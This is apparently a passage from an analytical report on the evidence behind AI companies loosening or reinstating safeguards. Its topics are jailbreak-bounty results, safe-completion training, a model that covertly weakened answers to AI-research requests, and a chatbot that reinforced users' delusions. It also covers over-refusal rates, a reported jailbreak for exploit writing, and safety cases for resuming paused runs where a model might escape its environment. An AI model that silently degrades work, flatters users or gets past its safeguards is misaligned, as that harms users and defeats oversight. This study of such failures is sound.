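| System | Real traffic refused | Attack attempts | High-risk attacks found | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
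| Two-stage version | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Final version | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

Cunningham and colleagues emphasise that the final version refuses 0.05% of traffic, compared with 0.38% in the 2025 paper, which would be a fall of 87%. However, their own build of the previous generation refused only 0.073%, and the fall from that baseline is about a third. The final version also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate versions. The reduction in computing power is much larger, since the final version uses 3.5% as much as the previous generation.

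The evidence on missed harms is weaker than the table suggests. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time, so the final version's better score could be due to chance. A large increase in misses over the old system is still unlikely, because the 95% upper limit on the final version's rate is about 0.024 per 1,000 attempts, 28% above the old system's measured rate.

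These calculations treat the attempts as independent, which they weren't. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments partway through. According to a footnote, expert attackers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic staff wrote the paper and ran the programme. The UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and FAR.AI, a research organisation, also attacked various versions, but the figures in the table come from Anthropic's programme.

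### Safe-completion training

OpenAI changed the model's training instead of adding a better filter. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) that the company's earlier models learned to comply or refuse according to what the user seemed to intend. This made them easy to fool, and they readily refused requests that sounded harmful. For example, o3 gave full technical details for setting off a fireworks compound when the question was phrased as an engineering problem, but refused when asked for the same information more bluntly.

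With safe-completion training, OpenAI rewards the model according to its answer:

r = h × s

Here s measures how well the answer follows OpenAI's content policy and h measures how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. A clearly dangerous answer gets no reward, however helpful, and a curt refusal gets little. The model gets the most reward by answering as fully as the policy allows or by suggesting a safe alternative. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way, withheld the figures when asked the fireworks question and referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data.

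OpenAI loosened the policy itself at the same time. Under the old rules, the model refused anything that looked too much like advice on wrongdoing. It may now give general information that wouldn't make the harmful act materially easier, such as a broad overview of how car thieves work. Some answers that broke the old policy are acceptable under the new one, so a count of violations under the new policy can fall even though the answers are no safer.

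The cleanest test compared two versions of a small reasoning model that differed only in their safety training. The team ran both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, took four answers to each and had another model grade them. The safe-completion version gave fewer unsafe answers than the other version to dual-use prompts and about as many to harmless and malicious ones. The team measured false refusals indirectly, with a helpfulness score from 1 to 4 on which a flat refusal gets 1. Among safe answers, the safe-completion version scored slightly higher on harmless and dual-use prompts and more than a point higher on malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, it was as safe as the other version and scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

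The new version did worse in one area, giving slightly more unsafe answers to malicious prompts about illegal activity, although Yuan and colleagues argue that these failures were probably less serious. They also compared o3 with the reasoning version of GPT-5. Unsafe answers fell by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differ in so many ways that the training method may not explain the drop.

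OpenAI also had outside reviewers compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. The reviewers didn't see the company's policy, so its new wording couldn't sway them. For the small model, they rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained answer more helpful 30% of the time. This is good evidence that OpenAI did more than redefine what counts as safe. However, OpenAI chose the reviewers for their record on knowledge work, and people without specialist training may not notice technical detail that would help someone build a weapon.

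*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a study by university researchers, tested one of the method's assumptions, that a general answer to a risky question is usually safe. The researchers wrote 115 sets of prompts, each with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, and gave them to 20 models. General answers to the ambiguous prompts were often unsafe, because they could reveal how something works or where it is weak. The models did much better when they turned the request into a safer task and answered that one in detail. They failed more often on requests for explanations or troubleshooting than on requests for step-by-step plans.

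Uppaal and colleagues didn't compare models before and after safe-completion training, so their results don't contradict OpenAI's. They also tested the models they used to write the prompts (GPT-5.4) and grade the answers (Claude Sonnet 4.6). The study shows why an average safety score can mislead. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B had similar averages, but GPT-5.4 more often answered all three versions of a task safely. A developer could loosen a model's training and report an unchanged average even though the model had become less reliable on the ambiguous requests.

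### Claude Fable 5 from launch to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has much stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model but was available only to a small group of vetted security partners. Fable 5's filters redirected almost all biology queries to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to a summary of the launch by the firm Winsome Marketing, fallbacks of all kinds occurred in under 5% of sessions, and Anthropic described the filters as "deliberately tuned conservatively". Anthropic later explained that it could have held the model back until it had a more precise biology filter, but that this would have taken weeks or months.

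Fable 5 could also give a weaker response, without telling the user, if a request looked like work on building advanced AI models. The programmer Simon Willison writes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) that Anthropic had disclosed this in the system card, the long technical report that accompanies a model, but Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that the documentation didn't mention it. Many users were surprised and angry. Dean W. Ball, a research fellow who writes about AI, called the practice "shockingly hostile".

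By 11 June, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limits visible. Users would see each fallback, and software developers would get a reason for each refusal. Anthropic said a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses. It had chosen a hidden safeguard so that it could target the limits more narrowly, release them sooner and cause very few false positives.

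Anthropic kept the restriction but stopped hiding it, which disappointed Willison, who wanted the company to drop the whole category. The reversal came two days after launch, during an outcry, and Anthropic cited no new measurements, so pressure is the obvious explanation. The change is still easy to defend. When limits are hidden, neither users nor researchers measuring over-refusal can tell whether a poor answer came from a filter or from the model doing badly. Nobody outside the company could check the claim of very few false positives.

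On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Amazon researchers had reported a way to get Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the technique was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. It added that testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

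The public saw little of the government's evidence. Bright Defense's *Claude Fable 5 Restored After U.S. Lifts Export Controls*, a security vendor's account that relies on Reuters, says the order cited possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia and elsewhere. It also says the government never disclosed how much evidence such an order requires. Outsiders therefore had as much trouble judging this restriction as they usually have judging a relaxation.

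### The stricter cyber filter and the safety margin

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to recognise the reported technique. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging work. Anthropic didn't say how much more. It also said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, had tried both the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". This is a kind of outside test, but Anthropic gave the result in one sentence, without any figures.

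Tom's Hardware objected that a classifier tuned to one known technique does nothing about techniques that nobody has found yet. The objection is fair, because the 99% figure covers only the known technique. Even with that technique, if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic replies that whatever gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

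Anthropic had also tested several other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. All of them, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code that exploited the flaw. If the company is right that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, its new filter blocked some harmless coding and added very little safety, and the company would have good reason to loosen it again. Political pressure seems to have pushed this constraint towards being too strict.

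Anthropic's safety margin helps explain why it regarded the bypass as minor. Anthropic divides security requests into harmless ones, ambiguous ones (such as finding a flaw, which defenders and attackers both do) and clearly harmful ones. The filter blocks the last two groups, plus a margin of the harmless requests that most resemble them. The margin catches harmful requests that look more innocent than they are. It also limits the damage from weak jailbreaks, because a technique that gets only slightly past the filter will usually unlock something harmless. Anthropic considered Amazon's technique a weak jailbreak of this kind. More serious jailbreaks unlock a particular harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

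When a developer narrows the margin, a weak jailbreak that used to reach only harmless content may start to reach something dangerous. A tester who sends the same plainly worded harmful prompts to the old and new filters can miss this, because both may block all of them. Testers also have to attack the new filter and examine what gets through. The severity of the results matters too. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily they could find it.

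In *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Mitchell (2026) reported in July that Anthropic has a middle category of security prompts that it allows but monitors. A developer could loosen a safeguard without dropping it altogether by moving requests from the blocked category to the monitored one.

### The biology update of 7 August

Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter about two months after launch. The company says it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. It asked internal and external experts to comment on the changes, wrote new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research. In the company's tests, the update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products.

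The method is credible because Sharma and colleagues had already found that listing permitted content is essential for limiting over-refusal. The change should help people understand a lab result, a symptom or a biology lesson, and let clinicians use the model for more of their work. It does little for professional biologists, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model, now Claude Opus 5. Anthropic plans to serve these biologists through vetted access.

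The announcement attributes the improvement to a classifier better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. But its diagram also shows the boundary moving through the safety margin towards the dual-use content. The update therefore probably combined a better classifier with a narrower margin, and the 85% figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

| What a reader would want to know | What the body of the announcement provides |
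|---|---|
| Change in biology fallbacks | A fall of about 85%, in Anthropic's own tests |
| Miss rate of the old and new filters | No figures, only "still generally trigger" |
| Number and type of harmful test prompts | No details |
| Resistance of the new filter to jailbreaks | A statement that classifiers need it, but no results |
| Role of outside experts | Comments on the changes |
| Outside test of the finished filter | No mention of one |

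"Generally" could mean 99% of harmful requests or 90%. The two hypothetical filters differed only in that percentage, and both cut blocks by 85%. The difference matters more here than for most products because Anthropic believes Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon.

Anthropic can measure this. Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges in which attackers tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If an old filter missed 1% of such a set and a new one missed 2%, the misses would rise from 70 to 140, which would be hard to overlook. Replaying old attacks would still bias the comparison in favour of the new filter, so the company would also need to pay people to try new attacks on it, as it has done before.

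There may be good reasons to keep some of this private. Sharma and colleagues left out details of their method to protect the system, and a list of the harmful requests that get past a filter would help attackers. But an overall miss rate reveals far less. Cunningham and colleagues published attack rates for a filter they describe as production-grade, so Anthropic doesn't seem to consider such numbers too dangerous to release.

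Outsiders can check for false positives. For example, they could give the updated model the medical questions that Okonkwo and colleagues used and count how many it still refuses. Missed harms are much harder for them to measure. A tester would have to make forbidden requests and then judge whether the answers could really help someone build a weapon, which takes rare expertise and could itself be dangerous.

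### What the published figures suggest about motive

In both announcements, Anthropic gave a number only for the effect that people had been complaining about. After complaints from officials in June, it tightened the cyber filter and reported how many attacks this blocked, with only a general warning about harmless coding. In August the complaints came from users, and Anthropic gave a number for the fallbacks it removed by loosening the biology filter, but only a general assurance about harmful requests. This pattern is only weak evidence of motive, because a company under pressure would probably communicate this way, but so would a company that had done careful work and wanted to answer the complaint.

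The omission of the miss rate is somewhat more suspicious, because Anthropic has published comparable figures for other filters. However, those figures appeared in research papers, and product announcements are usually shorter and less technical, which makes the omission less suspicious. The safety of the change is still just as uncertain without the figure.

Some of the history favours an evidence-driven explanation. Anthropic had described the launch filter as deliberately broad and narrowed it after several weeks of work, as one would expect if it had released a crude filter as a stopgap. But the stopgap was partly a commercial decision, since Anthropic preferred an early launch with many false positives to a later one with fewer. Starting with such a broad filter also made a large improvement easier to achieve. A company that starts by blocking almost everything in a field can report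 an 85% reduction and still have a filter stricter or less accurate than its competitors'.

Good test results don't rule out a commercial motive. Cunningham and colleagues said they wanted to reduce refusals and computing costs, which had made the older classifiers hard to deploy. They also published figures on missed harms, which support the new design regardless of the company's motive.

The tests would be better evidence of motive if Anthropic had published a pass mark in advance. On 30 June, Anthropic promised to keep reducing false positives in its cyber filters, but it didn't set a maximum miss rate for looser versions. In August, it reported that its staff had checked the new biology classifier before release, but it didn't say what result would have made them keep the old one.

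## Usage data and vetted access as grounds for loosening

Testing with prepared prompts can show whether a safeguard catches a known kind of request, but not how many real users are at risk or what they will do once the safeguard is looser. To find that out, a developer can study its usage records. It can also loosen the safeguard for a small group of vetted users and watch what happens before loosening it for everyone.

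ChatGPT's mental-health restrictions are a good test case for what usage records can prove. Within about two weeks in October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would relax the restrictions and published figures on users in distress, and a former safety lead asked the company for proof.

### The announcement and the demand for proof

On 14 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution over mental health. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI* reported that he conceded this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many users without such problems. He said OpenAI had now "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and had new tools, so it could safely relax the restrictions in most cases. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025)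 reported that ChatGPT would get more personality and answer requests it used to block, and that from about December it would also write erotica for "verified adults".

Altman described the change as based on evidence, but OpenAI also had commercial reasons to loosen. Axios noted that the change could help it sell subscriptions. Fortune (2025) cited Deutsche Bank research that found that European demand for those subscriptions was flat and that spending on ChatGPT had "stalled". Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, pointed out that rivals such as Elon Musk's xAI already offered more sexually explicit chatbots. None of this makes the mental-health claim false, but it gave outsiders a good reason to ask for the evidence.

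Steven Adler led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021, when the company discovered that a text game built on its models kept turning into sexual fantasies, some of them involving children or violence. One analysis classed more than 30% of the players' conversations as explicitly lewd, and OpenAI banned erotic uses. In an essay for the New York Times, reprinted as DT Next's *Moral hazard*, Adler explained that the problem was users' intense attachments to chatbots, not erotica itself. He said these attachments could be dangerous for people with mental-health problems, and OpenAI had no tools to manage them safely.

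Adler asked OpenAI for proof that the risks had fallen, rather than a permanent ban. He also wanted it to publish regular reports on those risks, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit do with other safety data. He had reason to distrust assurances because, in the spring of 2025, OpenAI had released and then withdrawn a version of ChatGPT that reinforced users' delusions. The company later admitted that it hadn't tested for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Adler put the computing cost of such a test at under $10.

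### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI released its figures on 27 October in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). They describe an updated model that OpenAI had put into ChatGPT on 3 October, eleven days before Altman's post, so he may well have had evidence when he wrote it. OpenAI had written detailed guides to good and bad replies in three areas and asked outside clinicians to review its definitions. It used the guides both to train the model and to score it.

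| | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users who show possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages that show possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired replies in real traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Difficult test conversations handled as intended, August model | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| The same, October model | 92% | 91% | 97% |
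| Fall in undesired replies as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The user and message shares are estimates from real traffic, and some people belong in more than one column. In the suicide column, the share of users counts people whose conversations show explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

Even a small share of ChatGPT's users is a large number of people. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the October shares still held then, about 630,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

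OpenAI estimated the fall in undesired replies by comparing the October model with the version of GPT-5 it had released on 15 August, both in real conversations and on sets of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations. Automated graders scored the difficult sets. Psychiatrists and psychologists also rated more than 1,800 replies, but they compared the October model with the older GPT-4o, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the others.

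### How far the figures support the claim

The model almost certainly improved, but the size of the improvement is much less certain. The automated grading, the clinicians' assessments and the estimates from real traffic all showed improvement. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab, who had worked with OpenAI on an earlier study, also found the new model significantly better in simulated mental-health crises.

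OpenAI wrote the guides, trained the model on them and then used other models to grade the replies, but a reply can match the guide and still fail the person reading it. The size of the improvement also depends on the test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the failure rate fell from 72.7% to 7.4% on a new mental-health test, a drop of 90%, and from 12.6% to 6.7% on an older test about users who intend to harm themselves, a drop of 47%. OpenAI had built the new test around cases its existing models handled badly, and ran the August model on it only afterwards. A model trained to fix those weaknesses should do much better on such a test, but its gain in ordinary use may be smaller. OpenAI cautions that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

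The clinicians are a better check because they could disagree with the guides. But they belonged to OpenAI's network, and some of its members had helped write the ideal replies. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If they had rated half of the replies acceptable, they would have agreed 50% of the time by guessing, so their ratings are informative but noisy.

Estimating how many users are in distress is harder still. When a condition is rare, even an accurate detector can raise more false alarms than correct ones, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of other users. It flags about 0.163% of all users, and about six in ten of those flags are wrong. Halving the true number of cases would reduce the flagged share by only 19%, while halving the false alarms would reduce it by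 31% with no change in anyone's condition. OpenAI may correct for such errors, but its post includes no error rates for the detectors.

Adler was partly right to complain that OpenAI had left out the historical comparisons that would show whether things had improved. OpenAI did compare the replies of two models released seven weeks apart, but it gave no earlier estimate of the share of users in distress, so outsiders couldn't tell whether that share was rising or falling. Even a falling share wouldn't have proved that the chatbot had become safer, because many of the troubles people bring to it have other causes.

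A more serious gap is that all of these figures on missed harms describe ChatGPT before the promised relaxation, so they don't show whether a version with more personality would handle a crisis as well. Emotional reliance seems most likely to get worse if a chatbot becomes warmer or starts writing erotica. OpenAI also gave no figures for false positives, meaning how often restrictions spoil a harmless conversation, under either the strict or the loose setting.

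The figures do support a narrower argument for loosening. If well under 1% of users show signs of danger in a given week, and OpenAI can recognise them, it doesn't need to restrict everyone. It already sends sensitive conversations to safer models, and it could keep the strict rules only for those. An accurate detector would be a sound reason to relax a blanket rule, but the argument depends on how many people the detector misses. If it missed one in ten of the 1.35 million users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 135,000 people a week would get the looser rules.

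In an earlier post, OpenAI had admitted that some content got through because its classifier rated the content as less serious than it was, and that its safeguards needed to be more reliable in long conversations. In October, it reported over 95% reliability on a new set of difficult long conversations. That partly addresses the concern, though the company again wrote the test.

OpenAI has enough users to test a relaxation directly. It could give the looser setting to a small random group of adults and compare their signs of distress with those of a similar group on the strict setting. The same detector would cover both groups, so its errors would largely cancel out. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 0.15% to 0.18% in the share of users showing distress, OpenAI would need about 290,000 users in each group, or 0.03% of its weekly audience. False alarms would raise that number,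 but OpenAI would still have enough users. The experiment would expose some vulnerable people to the looser setting, though far fewer than a general release would.

OpenAI's later updates don't supply the missing trend. The February 2026 post has no new estimates of how many users are in distress. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), from May, reports that safe replies in long conversations about suicide and self-harm "improved by 50%" in internal tests. Without the starting score, that could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The update lets ChatGPT use short notes about warning signs in a user's earlier conversations. This time OpenAI did check whether the change made everyday chats worse, and users had no meaningful preference between replies written with the notes and without them.

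### Age checks and the end of adult mode

Erotica was the part of Altman's plan that depended on knowing who the user was. OpenAI missed the December date, and its head of applications, Fidji Simo, said that month she expected the feature in the first quarter of 2026, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Brings Age Prediction On ChatGPT To Reduce Exposure To Adult Content* (2026). On 20 January, OpenAI began using a model to estimate which accounts belong to people under 18.

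OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that the model bases its prediction on how long an account has existed, when and how its owner uses it, and what age the owner gave. If the model predicts that a user is under 18, or if OpenAI isn't confident of the user's age, ChatGPT applies extra protections, including limits on sexual role play. An adult mistaken for a teenager can restore full access with a selfie, so a false positive does relatively little harm, which justifies a strict threshold. Still, TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults stuck in the teenage version who resented having to hand over more personal details to get out.

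For adult content, the dangerous error is classifying a child as an adult. OpenAI's post gives no accuracy figures, and press reports differ slightly. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) put the error rate in internal tests at about 10% of users. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reported that the system classified minors as adults in about 12% of cases. It also put ChatGPT's underage audience at 100 million a week, which would mean about 12 million minors classified as adults.

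Altman had promised erotica to verified adults, but The Next Web reported that OpenAI's approach relied on predicted age, not hard identity checks. OpenAI does have a stronger check, run by an outside firm called Persona. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country, and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. If OpenAI had required this of everyone who wanted adult content, far fewer children would have got through, though many adults would probably have declined to show a passport.

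Even a perfect age check wouldn't address Adler's main worry, since adults become attached to chatbots too. One of the deaths in his essay was that of a 35-year-old man who had called a ChatGPT persona his "beloved". Age checks could justify lifting a restriction that exists only to protect children, but OpenAI had another reason for its ban on erotica as well.

In March 2026, OpenAI postponed the feature again. A spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on work that was a higher priority for more users, such as improving intelligence and personality, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*. Later that month, OpenAI put the plan on hold indefinitely, telling the Financial Times that it first wanted long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachments. When AFP asked for more, a spokesperson had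 "nothing further to add", according to Inquirer's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

People close to the company gave journalists other reasons. Engineers had trouble training the model to write erotica reliably. The Next Web reported that when they used data with sexual content, the model also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. Some investors saw a "relatively small upside" compared with the risk to OpenAI's reputation. The company's advisers on well-being had unanimously opposed the plan, The Decoder reported, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". In *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, Thubron linked the decision to a wider shift towards products for businesses.

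OpenAI's stated reason is hard to reconcile with the confidence it showed in October. The company now treated emotional attachment as an open research question, although concern about attachment had led to its 2021 ban and Altman had already announced a launch date. The trouble with training suggests that OpenAI announced the relaxation before it had a system fit to release. Adler's demand for proof now looks justified, at least for this part of the plan.

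However, the reversal doesn't show that evidence drove the decision. Flat subscriptions had given OpenAI a reason to launch, and by March nervous investors and lawsuits over users' deaths gave it reasons to stop. It may have changed its mind because of what it learned about the risk, because the project no longer looked profitable, or both. OpenAI also named a subject for research but no result that would settle the question, so outsiders have no standard for judging a later launch.

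Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (September 2026) reported that the adult-content option still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content. Meanwhile, OpenAI has used its age checks to tighten safeguards. Its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026) says the company automatically places users it estimates to be under 18 in a version with stronger protections.

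### Loosening a safeguard for vetted users

With *vetted access*, a developer checks users' identity and purpose and loosens a safeguard only for those who pass. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's trusted access for cyber work apply the idea to computer security.

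Vetting a user can provide evidence that the request lacks. Anyone can type that they have permission, as some of the students in Campbell and colleagues' study did, but an employer's confirmation or an identity document is harder to fake.

The lower the developer's blocking threshold, the stronger the vetting check has to be. Suppose a toxicology question from a member of the public has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, the developer blocks anything above 1 in 10,000, and the check admits every honest researcher. If the check also admits 1% of people with harmful plans, the same question from a vetted user has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful, and the developer should answer it. If it admits half of them, the chance is about 1 in 2,000, and the developer should still block the question. In this example, the check has to stop about 90% of people with harmful plans to justify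 the looser setting.

Vetting users for expertise lowers the probability of misuse but may raise the damage from each case, because a trained virologist who intended harm could do more with an answer than an amateur could. Thieves can also take over an approved account, and a legitimate laboratory can employ a dishonest technician. A developer therefore needs to keep monitoring vetted users.

A vetted programme can also produce evidence in stages. The developer admits a small group, studies what they ask and what the looser safeguard lets through, and widens access if the results are good. It learns which legitimate requests the old filter blocked and can use them to train a better one. It can also test its monitoring by sending harmful requests from its own accounts and counting how many the monitor catches.

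Outsiders could judge such a programme if the developer published how many people it admitted and turned away, how many of their requests it reviewed, how many cases of misuse it confirmed, and how many of its own test requests the monitor caught. They would need the last number to interpret the others. If 5,000 vetted users go a year without a confirmed case, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.06% for the share who misused their access. If the monitor catches only one misuser in five, the limit rises to about 0.3%.

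### Why good conduct by vetted users says little about the public

A clean record among vetted users can support keeping the vetted-access programme or admitting more people through the same vetting. It is poor evidence for giving everyone the same access, because vetting is meant to exclude the people that the filter for general users is meant to stop.

Suppose a developer can't tell whether one in 10,000 members of the public would misuse a capability or one in 1,000. Its vetting admits every honest applicant and only 1% of the dangerous ones. Among 5,000 vetted users, it should expect 0.005 misusers at the lower public rate and 0.05 at the higher one. The chance of having no misusers at all is 99.5% in the first case and 95.1% in the second. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.05, so a year without misuse is almost no evidence about which rate is correct.

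Vetted users also behave differently because the developer knows who they are. They could lose their access, job or freedom, while someone with a throwaway account risks much less. A general release would also attract people who never applied to the programme because they knew they would fail the check or didn't want to leave a record.

A developer learns more from bad conduct in a vetted programme than from good conduct. If identified professionals misuse a capability despite checks and monitoring, anonymous users will probably misuse it more. The programme can therefore give the developer good reason to delay a general release, though it can do little to justify one.

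Evidence about how a filter performs carries over to the public better than evidence about how vetted users behave. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a new classifier for images of child sexual abuse that it had tested with partner organisations. In those tests, it flagged 48% fewer images but detected the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). That result doesn't depend on how well the partners behaved, so it should hold elsewhere as long as the images are similar and nobody has learned to disguise them. A developer that wants to loosen a public biology or security filter could likewise use its vetted users' requests to measure false positives, but not to measure how many harmful requests the filter misses.

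## Safety arguments for ending a pause

A paused training run has no users, so a developer who wants to restart it can't cite usage data or a good record among vetted customers. The developer has to use tests and repairs to argue that the run is now safe enough. In 2026, OpenAI ended three pauses and Anthropic ended part of one.

How well outsiders can judge a restart depends partly on the developer's *resumption condition*, its statement of what must be true before work starts again. An outsider could check a condition such as "no more than two serious violations in 500 test runs", but only the company can tell whether it has met one such as "once we are confident in our safeguards".

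### What a safety case contains

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a developer's step-by-step argument, based on evidence, that its system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power companies already write safety cases. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the debate about safety cases for the most advanced AI is still at an early stage.

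A safety case consists of an objective, arguments, evidence and a scope. For a training run, the objective might be that the model won't reach any outside computer without permission. The argument might be that the model can't leave its test environment and that, even if it did, staff would stop it before it caused harm. The evidence would be test results supporting each half of that argument. The scope would name the model, the servers and the amount of further training the argument covers.

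The reader of a safety case should assume the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. A list of precautions is therefore not a safety case. A company that says it has tightened its network restrictions still has to explain why they are now enough.

In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues count a risk as unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more. No developer could confirm directly that a system stays below that limit, because this would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event, by the rule of three. A developer making a safety case therefore breaks the overall safety claim into smaller claims that it can test, such as that the model can't complete one necessary step of an attack, and argues that the risk is low enough if they all hold.

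For a training pause, the scope of the safety argument needs special care because the model starts changing again as soon as training resumes. The same sketch allows a limited amount of further improvement and requires a new safety case once the model exceeds that limit.

### A higher bar for restarting

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme with two thresholds in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). One triggers a pause, and the other, which is harder to meet, allows work to resume. The gap makes it harder for a developer to restart on the basis of a lucky test result.

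Suppose a developer pauses a model if it breaks its restrictions in five or more of 100 independent test runs, and the model's true violation rate is 5%. If the developer may restart the model after a repeat test with four or fewer violations, it could fix nothing and still have a 44% chance of passing each test, and a 94% chance of passing at least one of five. Allowing at most one violation lowers those chances to less than 4% and about 17%.

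The stricter test also delays some safe work, because a repaired model with a true violation rate of 1% would fail it about 26% of the time. More testing reduces both errors. With 500 runs and a limit of ten violations, the repaired model would fail only about 1% of the time and the unchanged model would almost never pass.

A higher bar also makes sense because most pauses start with a problem that the developer's earlier tests missed. Passing the same tests again should therefore count for less than it did before.

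The scheme doesn't define adequate safeguards for each dangerous capability, which is the hardest part. A model that has learned to break into computers keeps that skill during a pause, so the threshold for resuming has to be based on how well the safeguards contain the model. The threshold for stopping is usually based on what the model can do, so a developer can't just add a margin to it to get the threshold for resuming.

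### Frameworks that say when to stop

In the summer of 2026, a critic on a forum for AI safety researchers complained that developers' safety frameworks specify when to stop but hardly ever what must be true to restart. After a literature search, the critic reported that every number developers had committed to in advance was a capability level that would force them to act. The critic found no comparable numbers for resuming work, except a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND that covers only how well a company protects its model files from theft. The critic also called phrases such as "reduced to an acceptable level" circular.

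The published texts mostly support the complaint. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made an early comparison of three companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that all three set conditions for halting development when protections fall short. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks if a model under development reaches the Critical level, at which it could create unprecedented routes to severe harm. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. But the critic pointed out that a halt at the Critical level lasts until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet "a Critical standard", and said that OpenAI had never published that standard.

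The other large developers used similar wording in 2025, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic called for an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models "to acceptable levels". Google DeepMind said that the appropriate governance bodies would approve its response plan. These passages say more about who decides than about what the decision-makers have to find. (Anthropic has since rewritten its policy and narrowed its promise to pause.)

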